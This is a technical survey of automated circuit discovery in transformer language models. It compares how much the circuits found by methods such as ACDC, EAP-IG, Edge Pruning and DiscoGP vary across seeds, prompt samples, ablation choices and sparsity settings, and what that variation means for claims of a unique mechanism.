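# Multiple equally faithful circuits in automated circuit discovery

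## What is a discovered circuit, and when are two equally faithful?

Automated circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the small set of connections inside a trained language model that accounts for one behaviour, such as supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers first traced these connections by hand, one experiment at a time. Search algorithms now do much of that work. They take a model, a set of prompts and a few settings, and return a set of connections called a circuit.

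Two runs of an automated circuit search with different random seeds or slightly different settings often return circuits that share few connections but score about equally well. How to interpret this result depends on what counts as a connection, what happens to the connections left out, and what the score measures.

### The model as a graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each component reads from this stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads are components that move information between token positions, and MLP blocks are components that transform the information at a single position.

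Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to any component is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier components. An experimenter can keep or replace each term of that sum separately. We can therefore draw the model as a computational graph in which the components are nodes and each term is an edge from the component that produced it to the component that receives it. A head in the first layer has a direct edge to a head in the last, because its output remains in the sum that every later layer receives.

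Researchers usually test circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one MLP block. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the model's graph. Of these, 31,320 lead into attention heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks, and 157 into the final output. This count treats each head as having three inputs: the query and the key, which together determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. With one input per head, the graph would have only 11,611 edges. Researchers can also make the graph finer by splitting the nodes into single neurons or giving each token position its own copy of the nodes, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) points out.

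A circuit is a subset of these edges that a researcher proposes as the explanation for one behaviour. GPT-2 small has 2^32,491 possible subsets, a number with nearly 9,800 digits, so every method has to take a shortcut instead of trying them all.

### One task, and three ways to cut an edge

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard task, indirect object identification (IOI). After "John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The paper's prompts came from 15 templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots for names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two names' logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities) was 3.56. A gap of that size makes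 "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Most methods also need a corrupted version of each prompt, which has the same structure but lacks the clue to the answer. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally". Nothing in the prompt then favors Mary over John, so the model gives the two names about equal probability.

Cutting an edge, or ablating it, means replacing the signal it carries. Resampling ablation (also called "interchange ablation" or "patching") uses the signal from the same edge on another prompt, usually the corrupted twin. Mean ablation uses the average signal over many prompts, and zero ablation sets the signal to zero.

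To test a circuit under resampling, Hanna and colleagues first run the model on the twin and store every component's output. They then run it on the clean prompt, but give each component the sum of freshly computed outputs along the circuit's edges and stored outputs along all other edges. The result matches the model's normal run on the clean prompt if the circuit contains every edge, and its run on the twin if the circuit contains none.

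Researchers disagree about which replacement is right. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and argued that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may rely on the average signal as a constant offset, and removing it does damage unrelated to the task. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) take the opposite side in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. They measured how similar the signals on each edge are before and after ablation, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For IOI, the similarity was 0.996 under resampling and 0.943 under mean ablation, but 0.597 when they swapped in an unrelated sentence. They conclude that a "removed" edge still carries most of its information. The 0.996 is weaker evidence against resampling than it looks, because the paired prompts share almost all their content and most of the signal concerns what they share. But it does show that a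 circuit found by resampling accounts for the difference between two nearly identical prompts, with the rest of the model still running.

A stricter notion requires the circuit to work without that background. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls such a circuit a sheaf: a part of the model that still performs the task when everything outside it is set to zero. Sheaves in that paper are selected by individual weights as well as edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses only edges, and "sheaf" has that narrower sense here. A circuit found by resampling may not be a sheaf. When Yu and colleagues zeroed everything outside one such circuit for the IOI task, its accuracy was 51.6%, close to chance.

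### How the searches choose edges

ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' method, is a greedy search that starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's signal with the corrupted one, and checks how much further the model's predictions have moved from the original. If the shift is smaller than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On a task about completing year ranges, it kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small. The procedure is deterministic, but it has two arbitrary settings, τ and the visiting order. The order matters because each decision depends on which edges have already been removed. If two edges carry the same signal, the first can be removed with little effect, and the second then looks essential. Conmy and colleagues list the order as a free setting and report one case where it changed their result.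 Heads within a layer run in parallel, as Chen and colleagues note, so their numbering is no reason to visit one before another.

ACDC is slow because every test needs a fresh run of the model. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effects of all edges at once. For each edge, it multiplies the change in signal between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the task score responds to a small change at that point. This takes two forward runs and one backward run for the whole model. The researcher then keeps the k edges with the largest scores, whatever their sign. The estimates are rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of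 single-edge patching. The gradient can also be close to zero at the clean prompt even when the full change has a large effect. To address this, EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points on the line between the corrupted input and the clean one; five points were enough. Neither method draws random numbers, but both involve arbitrary choices of k, the sample of prompts over which the scores are averaged, and the rule that turns scores into a circuit. Hanna and colleagues replaced the plain top-k rule with a greedy one because it gave more faithful circuits.

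Both approaches score edges one by one. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduces Edge Pruning, which adjusts all the edges together. Each edge gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of clean and corrupted signals. Training changes only the masks, not the model's weights. It brings the predictions closer to those of the full model, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. During training, each mask value is a random draw around a learned parameter, because a hard yes-or-no choice has no gradient. At the end, masks above a cut-off such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0. The researcher chooses the target and the cut-off.

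DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, also learns noisy masks, but an edge whose mask is off contributes zero, so it searches for sheaves. Its training objective adds three penalties. The first grows when the sheaf fails to give the full model's answer. The second, which Edge Pruning lacks, grows when the rest of the model, with the sheaf removed, doesn't give the possible answers equal probability. The third grows with the number of edges. The researcher has to choose two weights that balance the penalties. The masks' random draws and starting values differ from seed to seed.

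### Scores, and what it takes for two to be equal

Faithfulness is how closely the model restricted to a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the choice of measure matters.

Task accuracy is the simplest measure of faithfulness. For IOI, it is the share of prompts on which the restricted model ranks "Mary" above "John", and guessing gives 50%. KL divergence compares the two models' whole distributions over the next word by summing p·log(p/q) over the vocabulary, where p is the full model's probability for a word and q is the restricted model's. It is zero when the predictions are identical and has no upper limit. Recovered logit difference measures how much of the full model's logit gap between the names the circuit reproduces. If the gap is b for the full model on clean prompts, b′ for the full model on the corrupted twins, and m for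 the circuit, the score is (m − b′)/(b − b′). With b at 3.56 and b′ near zero, a circuit with a gap of 3.0 recovers 84%, just short of the 85% that Hanna and colleagues aim for. The score can exceed 100%. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the right name's logit, so a circuit that omits them may produce a larger gap than the full model.

Accuracy ignores the margin, so a circuit that gives "Mary" a slightly higher probability than the wrong name on every prompt scores the same as one that gives it a much higher probability. Yu and colleagues argued in 2024 that KL divergence, by contrast, penalises a circuit for changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the task. In their later tests on IOI, Edge Pruning and DiscoGP both reached 100% accuracy, but their KL divergences were 0.032 and 0.020 respectively.

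Papers usually report complement accuracy and sparsity alongside faithfulness. Complement accuracy is the model's accuracy when the circuit's edges are cut and all the others are kept. If it falls to the level of guessing, the circuit has captured everything the model needs for the task; if it stays high, the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit. Complement accuracy is a practical substitute for a harder test from Wang and colleagues, which requires a circuit and the full model to respond alike to the loss of any subset of the circuit's nodes. There are far too many subsets to check them all. Sparsity is the share of the model's edges that the circuit leaves out, and edge density is the share it keeps. A circuit of 200 edges in GPT-2 small has a density of 0.6%.

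Two circuits are therefore "equally faithful" only in the sense that they score similarly on the same kind of prompts, under one stated metric and one stated ablation. Researchers choose how close the scores must be. Chen and colleagues accept any circuit whose accuracy is no more than a tolerance ε below the full model's. The tests must also use the same rule for which edges stay on. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests that keep only the selected edges from tests that keep every outgoing edge of any component where a selected edge starts. The second kind restores many edges that the search had rejected. Similar scores do not by themselves establish that two circuits are equally good.

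### Measuring overlap

The standard way to compare two circuits is by their Jaccard overlap, which many papers call intersection over union (IoU). It is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number found in either. If one circuit has edges a, b, c and d and another has c, d, e and f, they share two of six edges, so their overlap is 33%, even though each shares half its edges with the other. For two circuits of k edges each that share t edges, the overlap is t/(2k − t). A low overlap can also result from a difference in sparsity alone. For example, a 200-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 400-edge circuit has an overlap of only 50% with it.

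A low overlap should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Suppose two searches each picked k edges at random from a graph with |E| edges. Each edge in the first circuit would have a k/|E| chance of being in the second, so the expected number of shared edges is k²/|E|. Substituting this for t gives an overlap of about k/(2|E| − k). For 200 edges in GPT-2 small, this is 0.3%, or about one shared edge on average. For 1,000 edges, it is 1.6%, so a 5% overlap between two 1,000-edge circuits is small but still about three times chance. The baseline is probably a little too low for working circuits, because their edges must form paths from input to output, and random edges mostly do not.

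For more than two circuits, mutual overlap is the number of edges present in all of them divided by the number present in at least one. Adding a circuit never increases this ratio, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many circuits were compared.

### "The" circuit

Wang and colleagues presented a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI and reported that it failed their hardest tests. Researchers nonetheless came to speak of "the IOI circuit", as Makou and colleagues observe. Conmy and colleagues, and later Syed and colleagues, graded their search methods by how well they recovered the edges of circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. This test is fair only if there is one correct circuit for each task. Chen and colleagues call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, which holds that each ability of a model rests on a unique, or nearly unique, internal mechanism.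 If the hypothesis is true and circuits capture that mechanism, searches that score equally well should return almost the same edges, apart from a few superfluous ones.

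## How much does the circuit change when the same method is run again?

The simplest way to test that prediction is to repeat a search on the same model and task, changing only something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, the order in which the algorithm visits the heads, the names in the prompts, or the sample of prompts.

Some of these changes keep the same prompts and others replace them. More data can reduce variation that comes from the sample of prompts, but not variation that appears when the prompts stay the same. Changing the "seed" can mean either kind of change. In Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, the seed sets the random draws used in the search. EAP has no random draws, and in some studies, such as *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the seed only selects the prompts.

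### Same prompts, different order or seed

Chen and colleagues repeated three searches on GPT-2 small. For ACDC, they kept the threshold at 0.00398 and varied only the order in which the search visits the heads within a layer. For Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, they changed the seed. These are their results for IOI:

| Search | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run | Mutual overlap | Average accuracy |
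|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, resampling ablation | 353 | 174 | 608 | 28.6% | 90.8% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 4.3% | 87.5% |
| Edge Pruning, task loss | 320 | 35 | 644 | 5.4% | 98.7% |
| Edge Pruning, KL loss | 499 | 226 | 787 | 28.7% | 97.0% |
| DiscoGP, 20 runs | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 0.3% | 99.95% |

Mutual overlap can only fall as runs are added, so the table does not rank the methods.

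ACDC is fairly stable under resampling, where the 174 common edges make up about half of an average circuit. Under zero ablation, the circuits are six times as large, and the common edges make up only 14% of an average one. The order in which ACDC tests edges can change the circuit this much because each cut depends on the cuts before it. ACDC's circuits are also the least accurate in the table, although the full model gets all of these prompts right.

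DiscoGP gives a cleaner test because its sheaves are almost perfectly accurate. Two IOI sheaves from different seeds had an overlap of 18.5%, so each shared a little under a third of its edges with the other. The overlap expected by chance is about 1.5%. On the other tasks, covering grammar and Python documentation, pairs from different seeds overlapped by 19.7% to 26.4%, and the sheaves were at least 97.3% accurate.

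The overlap among all 20 runs is weaker evidence than the overlap between pairs, because it can be tiny even when every run recovers a single true circuit fairly well. Suppose that a task had a true circuit of 500 edges and that each run independently found each edge with a probability of 80%. An edge would appear in all 20 runs with a probability of 0.8^20, or about 1%, so the runs would have only about six edges in common. Any two of those runs would still overlap by about 67%, whereas two DiscoGP runs overlap by about 20%.

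The 20 sheaves have 20 edges in common and together cover 6,560, about a fifth of the graph. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 15,000 edges. So the seed changes most of the edges, but the search still picks edges from the same region. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in another small model, Pythia-160M, where 20 runs shared 50 of 11,112 edges, though at an average accuracy of only 80%.

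### Why matching the whole output looks more stable

The overlap between the circuits Edge Pruning finds depends heavily on its objective. With the original objective, which minimises the KL divergence from the full model, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 0.340. When Chen and colleagues replaced this with a task-only loss, the lowest overlap fell to 0.064. On the Python documentation task, it fell from 0.344 to 0.109.

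The task loss rewards only the right answer, and many sets of edges can favor "Mary" over "John". Under the KL loss, an edge that slightly changes the probability of "her" or "the" also matters, so the loss favors keeping it in every run. Such edges raise the overlap between runs even if they have nothing to do with choosing between the names. Chen and colleagues give this explanation and consider the stability only apparent. The KL circuits are also larger, but size explains little of the gap, since it raises the overlap expected by chance only from 0.5% to 0.8%.

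The higher overlap may reflect real stability, because matching the whole distribution is a stricter standard and can leave fewer alternative circuits. But most users of an IOI circuit want to know whether the part that chooses the name is stable, and the higher overlap doesn't show that.

Some searches do give similar circuits from seed to seed. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains the model further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. Across three seeds, the median overlap was 0.53 for IOI and 0.83 for induction (continuing a repeated sequence), which are 205 and 243 times the overlap expected by chance. For IOI, 93% of the smaller circuit typically lay inside the larger one, so the circuits differed mostly in how many connections they had. Because the method changes the model's weights, we can't infer from this result whether the original model had one circuit.

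### Same method, different prompts

EAP gives the same circuit every time it receives the same prompts, so Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI prompts, using names with the same number of tokens. The circuits differed, and their overlap fell as k, the number of edges kept, rose. Chance alone would make the overlap rise with k, since larger random circuits share a larger proportion of their edges. The highest-scoring edges therefore seem fairly stable, and the disagreement grows further down the ranking. But these circuits performed poorly on IOI, so the experiment shows that EAP is sensitive to names, not that several good circuits exist.

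Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of the prompt sample more systematically. They used the bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts at random with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times in a dataset and others not at all. They then ran EAP-IG from scratch on each dataset. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a year range with a later year.

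The average overlap between circuits was 0.561. The average error was 0.440, meaning that on 44% of prompts a circuit's answer differed from the full model's. Many of these circuits were therefore not faithful at all, and their differences tell us little about equally faithful circuits. The averages also hide large differences between models and tasks. The table compares the bootstrap with a second test, in which Méloux and colleagues used new datasets from the same overall distribution:

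| Model and task | Overlap, bootstrap | Error, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Llama Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
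| Llama Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Llama Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small on agreement is trivial because that circuit consists of a single edge. Excluding that result, the average bootstrap overlap is 0.50. Other circuits in the study are also small. Llama's IOI circuit had seven edges under the default settings, and two seven-edge circuits that differ in only one edge have an overlap of 0.75.

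The rows with low error are the most useful. GPT-2 small's IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.67 with an error of 11%. Llama's greater-than circuits had an overlap of 0.42 with an error of 21%, and on new datasets the overlap rose to 0.74 while the error hardly changed. In these rows, circuits of about the same quality differ, but much of the difference goes away with other data.

For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes clustered around several values instead of one. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the search switches between distinct circuits that satisfy its criteria equally well, which would be a case of non-identifiability. But the clusters could also come from pruning. Implementations of EAP-IG commonly delete edges that no longer lie on a path from input to output, so losing one edge can remove a whole branch and split the circuits into groups, even if the scores barely change.

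### How a cut-off turns noise into different edges

Méloux and colleagues examined the scores of single edges before any selection to find where the instability begins. They computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each IOI prompt by replacing the edge's signal and measuring the change in the task score. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. So the effect of an edge varies from prompt to prompt, and EAP adds error to this variation.

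An edge's score can vary widely between prompts without making the circuit unstable, because the search averages over many prompts. If the score's standard deviation equals its mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the uncertainty to 10% of the mean, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to 1%. The instability comes from the cut-off, since a small change in score can move an edge near it into or out of the circuit.

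Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and the circuit has room for only one. With 100 prompts and EAP's level of noise, each estimate is off by about 0.1, twice the gap between the edges. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge scores higher in about 36% of samples, compared with about 23% for exact scores, which vary half as much. With 10,000 prompts and EAP's level of noise, it almost never does.

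A real circuit involves many such near-ties at once. Suppose that a search keeps 200 edges. Eighty of them score far above the cut-off and appear every time, while the other 120 come from a group of 480 edges with nearly equal scores. If noise decides which of the 480 are kept, two runs will share the 80 high-scoring edges and about 30 of the others, an overlap of 110/290, or 38%. Yet the two circuits may be almost equally faithful, because the edges that differ between them have nearly the same effect. This fits what Chen and colleagues saw with EAP, since more edges have similar scores further down the ranking, and a larger k therefore brings more near-ties.

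Removing disconnected edges can make the differences between circuits larger. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, set a target of 826 edges for each of two individual prompts. Removing the disconnected edges left one circuit with 712 edges and the other with 754.

Differences in edges don't always matter in practice. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds circuits among learned features of the model Gemma-2-2B and uses them to build vectors that are added to the model's activations to reduce toxic or sycophantic output. When the examples were resampled, the edge overlap was 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. But the vectors still pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Each vector averages over all the features in a circuit, so it depends little on which edges connect them.

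### A better score for each edge

If noisy scores cause part of the problem, a better estimator should help. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), which uses the same gradients as EAP-IG but weights them differently.

Suppose that the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in three steps. Let a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the values of one number in an edge's signal at the start and after each step, and let g₀, g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the task score with respect to that number at the start of each step. The two scores are:

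- EAP-IG: (a₃ − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/3
- CEAP: g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + g₂(a₃ − a₂)

An edge's score is a sum over all the numbers in its signal. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the signal by the average gradient, as if the signal changed by the same amount at every step. The signal usually changes unevenly even though the input moves in equal steps, because the layers in between are nonlinear. CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by the change in the signal during that step.

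Wu and colleagues give an example in which EAP-IG ranks two edges in the wrong order. The first edge's signal changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, and the output's gradient with respect to it is 1, 0 and 1. The largest change has no effect because the gradient is 0 at that step, so the edge's real effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. EAP-IG instead multiplies the total change, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gets about 1.11. The second edge changes by 1 at every step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so its real effect is 1, and EAP-IG scores it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge higher even though its real effect is smaller, while CEAP scores both edges correctly.

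They also prove more generally that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's underlying score always ranks the branches by how much patching each one changes the output, while EAP-IG's does not always do so. The residual stream is such a sum, but later layers transform it nonlinearly, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a whole transformer. The theorem also concerns accuracy, not variance, and an estimator that made the same mistake on every sample would consistently return the wrong circuit. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether CEAP makes circuits more stable.

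Wu and colleagues studied the IOI, agreement and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. For each task, they took about 10,000 prompts and drew four samples of 1,000. They ran both methods on each sample and compared all six pairs of circuits. They kept the templates separate because different sentence patterns tend to produce different circuits.

CEAP's overlap was higher than EAP-IG's or about the same. The paper's abstract says that CEAP can "substantially lessen" the variance, but the paper presents its results as curves over circuit size, without an overall figure for the improvement, which is unclear in some cases. CEAP's circuits were also not consistently more faithful. On GPT-2 XL, CEAP needed fewer edges for nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues point out that both methods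 compute their scores while the whole signal moves from corrupted to clean. When the circuit is tested, the excluded edges stay at their corrupted values, so the scores don't quite match the test conditions.

### How much of the variation is removable?

For EAP and its relatives, much of the variation seems removable. Across the same eight combinations of model and task, Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.56 with bootstrap samples and 0.79 with new datasets. The shortfall from perfect agreement was therefore about half as large with new datasets (0.21 rather than 0.44). This comparison is only a rough guide, because the two kinds of dataset may differ in other ways, and the error fell as well. Méloux and colleagues leave it to future work to properly separate estimation error from real variation across prompts.

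Studies of image models give similar evidence. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeated its search on vision transformers and found that the overlap between runs rose steadily with the size of the dataset. *Certified Circuits* (2026) changes the cut-off instead. It estimates how often each component would be selected under 1,000 random deletions and keeps only those whose probability of selection is clearly above a threshold, so it leaves out borderline components rather than filling a fixed number of places. Across 40 seeds and 100 image classes, the average overlap was 0.973. High overlap is expected because the method is designed to produce agreement, but the result suggests that borderline components cause much of the usual disagreement. It doesn't rule out other circuits that work equally well.

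Using more prompts makes the estimate of an edge's average effect more precise, but it doesn't make the effect the same on every prompt, so the average can still describe individual prompts badly.

The seed results for DiscoGP are harder to explain by estimation noise. The prompts and settings stayed the same and nearly every sheaf was close to perfect on the task, yet two sheaves shared less than a third of their edges. Better estimates of each edge's average effect would not single out one sheaf, because many different sets of edges satisfy the training objective. Some of the variation may still come from edges that do nothing useful. A sheaf of 1,000 edges can contain many of these, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the extra edges may be partly noise. If such edges explained all of the variation, a search that avoided the edges of earlier sheaves would soon stop finding sheaves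 that can do the task.

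## How much does it change with the method, the sparsity and the ablation?

A circuit search requires choosing a scoring method, a circuit size, an ablation and a unit of analysis, and published studies choose differently. These choices can change the circuit even more than a new seed or a new sample of prompts does. Some of them also change what the circuit has to explain, so two circuits found with different choices may not be competing explanations of the same thing.

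### Seven settings of one family of methods

Méloux and colleagues ran seven variants of EAP on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The variants differ in where they compute the gradients, whether they combine the scores by sum or median, and which ablation they use. The overlaps below are measured against a "median circuit" computed from all seven. The error is the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

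| Setting | Greater-than: edges | Overlap | Error | IOI: edges | Overlap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, resampling | 23 | 0.417 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.286 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG, resampling | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 | 7 | 0.182 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG, median score, resampling | 10 | 0.086 | 0.20 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG on activations, resampling | 17 | 0.098 | 0.20 | 12 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| Gradients at the two endpoints, resampling | 16 | 0.419 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.071 | 0.69 |
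| EAP-IG, mean ablation | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 | 7 | 0.182 | 0.72 |
| EAP-IG, mean ablation by token position | 33 | 0.298 | 0.41 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.82 |

On greater-than, six of the seven settings have an error of 19% or 20%, yet the overlap with the median circuit falls as low as 0.086. That lowest value belongs to the 10-edge circuit, which shares only three edges with the 28-edge median circuit. A low overlap can also reflect a difference in size rather than a disagreement. The 16-edge circuit from ordinary EAP-IG with resampling lies wholly inside the median circuit, and its overlap is 0.571 only because it is smaller.

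The IOI circuits differ just as much, but they are equally poor matches for the full model, giving a different answer from it on at least 69% of prompts.

The greater-than results also call for caution. All five circuits tested with resampling have the same KL divergence to two digits, although they range from 10 to 23 edges. The same is true on IOI for circuits of 3 to 12 edges. In the base version of Llama, a 7-edge and a 117-edge IOI circuit both have an error of 64%. So the scores seem to depend on the ablation and hardly at all on the edges. If an empty circuit would score about as well, these circuits are "equally faithful" only in a trivial sense.

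GPT-2 small has lower errors, but the same doubt applies. On IOI, a 5-edge circuit with an error of 10% shares one edge with a 20-edge circuit whose error is 11%. On subject-verb agreement, one setting returns 21 edges, and most others return a single edge that isn't among the 21. Their errors are 5% and 6%. One edge is unlikely to carry out agreement by itself, so the low error probably reflects an easy test.

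The circuits also vary less than the lowest overlaps suggest, because the settings mostly change which edges the search picks from a small pool. When Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%.

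Changing the scoring method can alter a circuit more than changing the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal passed backwards through the layers so that the total attribution stays constant. Across five models and six tasks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. These circuits consist of whole components rather than edges, which raises the 0.56 figure for reasons that have little to do with the tasks.

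### The ablation helps to define the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much a faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the model. They list six choices: what counts as a unit; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what replacement value to use; which token positions to ablate; whether to destroy the signal or restore it; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

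They then retested the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, which had recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference under mean ablation of whole nodes. Cutting edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. The median was well above 100% when they cut edges and respected the circuit's own token positions, which is the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had proposed. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and cutting at every token position also lowered them. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

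Faithfulness scores also depend on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

A small artificial model shows why there may be no neutral choice of ablation. Miller and colleagues used transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from short pieces of code, so the correct algorithm is known. One of them outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An attention head in this model uses an edge from the input only to get its position. The signal for a given position is the same in every prompt, so resampling replaces it with an identical one and the edge looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the signal and makes the edge essential.

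Both circuits are correct, but they explain different things. The resampling circuit explains what the model does once it has the positions, while the zero-ablation circuit also has to explain how the model gets them. Conmy and colleagues searched with resampling but graded the results against the edges needed under zero ablation, so all three search methods they compared seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for searching and grading, and had every method cut edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

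The same applies to IOI. Mean ablation preserves much of the information outside the circuit that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Under zero ablation, the circuit must also supply that information. This is probably part of why Chen and colleagues found much larger ACDC circuits under zero ablation than under resampling.

The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which circuit is found. Méloux and colleagues also corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, with strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits found in GPT-2 small changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap was most variable at around 0.2. Searches with weak and strong noise test different things, so they may return different edges.

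A low overlap between circuits found with different ablations is therefore poor evidence against a unique mechanism. The comparison between EAP-IG and RelP is more relevant because both methods are meant to estimate the importance of the same components. The DiscoGP runs are also more relevant because they differed only in their seed. But anyone who wants to use a circuit still needs to know which ablation was used to find it, so "the IOI circuit" is an incomplete description without the ablation.

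### When a smaller circuit lies inside a larger one

Whether a stricter sparsity setting returns the core of the circuit that a looser setting returns depends on the search.

EAP and related methods rank all the edges once, so the top 200 edges always lie inside the top 400. A greedy rule that adds one edge at a time has the same property if it starts from the same scores, because it builds the 400-edge circuit by adding to the 200-edge one. The 50% overlap between the two circuits then reflects only their difference in size, so it is more informative to report the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one, which here is 100%.

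These selection rules can leave edges that aren't on any complete path from input to output, and researchers then delete them. *MINAR* (2026), a study of networks trained to carry out algorithms, avoids this by adding complete paths. Smaller circuits stay nested inside larger ones after the deletion, because the larger circuit contains every complete path in the smaller one. But a circuit can gain several edges at once as it grows, because an edge with a high score may be missing from the smaller circuit only because the edge that connects it to the input ranks much lower.

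ACDC's circuits need not be nested, because each removal depends on the earlier ones, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also notes. Suppose that edges a and b carry much the same signal. Removing a alone costs 0.03, removing b alone costs 0.01, and removing both costs 0.50. ACDC tests a first:

- With a threshold of 0.05, it removes a. Removing b as well would now cost another 0.47, so it keeps b.
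- With a threshold of 0.02, it keeps a. Removing b then costs only 0.01, so it removes b.

The stricter and looser settings return no edges in common. A researcher who saw only one result would take its edge to be the essential one.

Edge Pruning and DiscoGP don't guarantee nesting either. Both methods retrain the masks for each sparsity setting, and the new run can settle on a different set of edges. A researcher therefore needs to repeat the search at each sparsity level to separate the effect of size from the effect of retraining.

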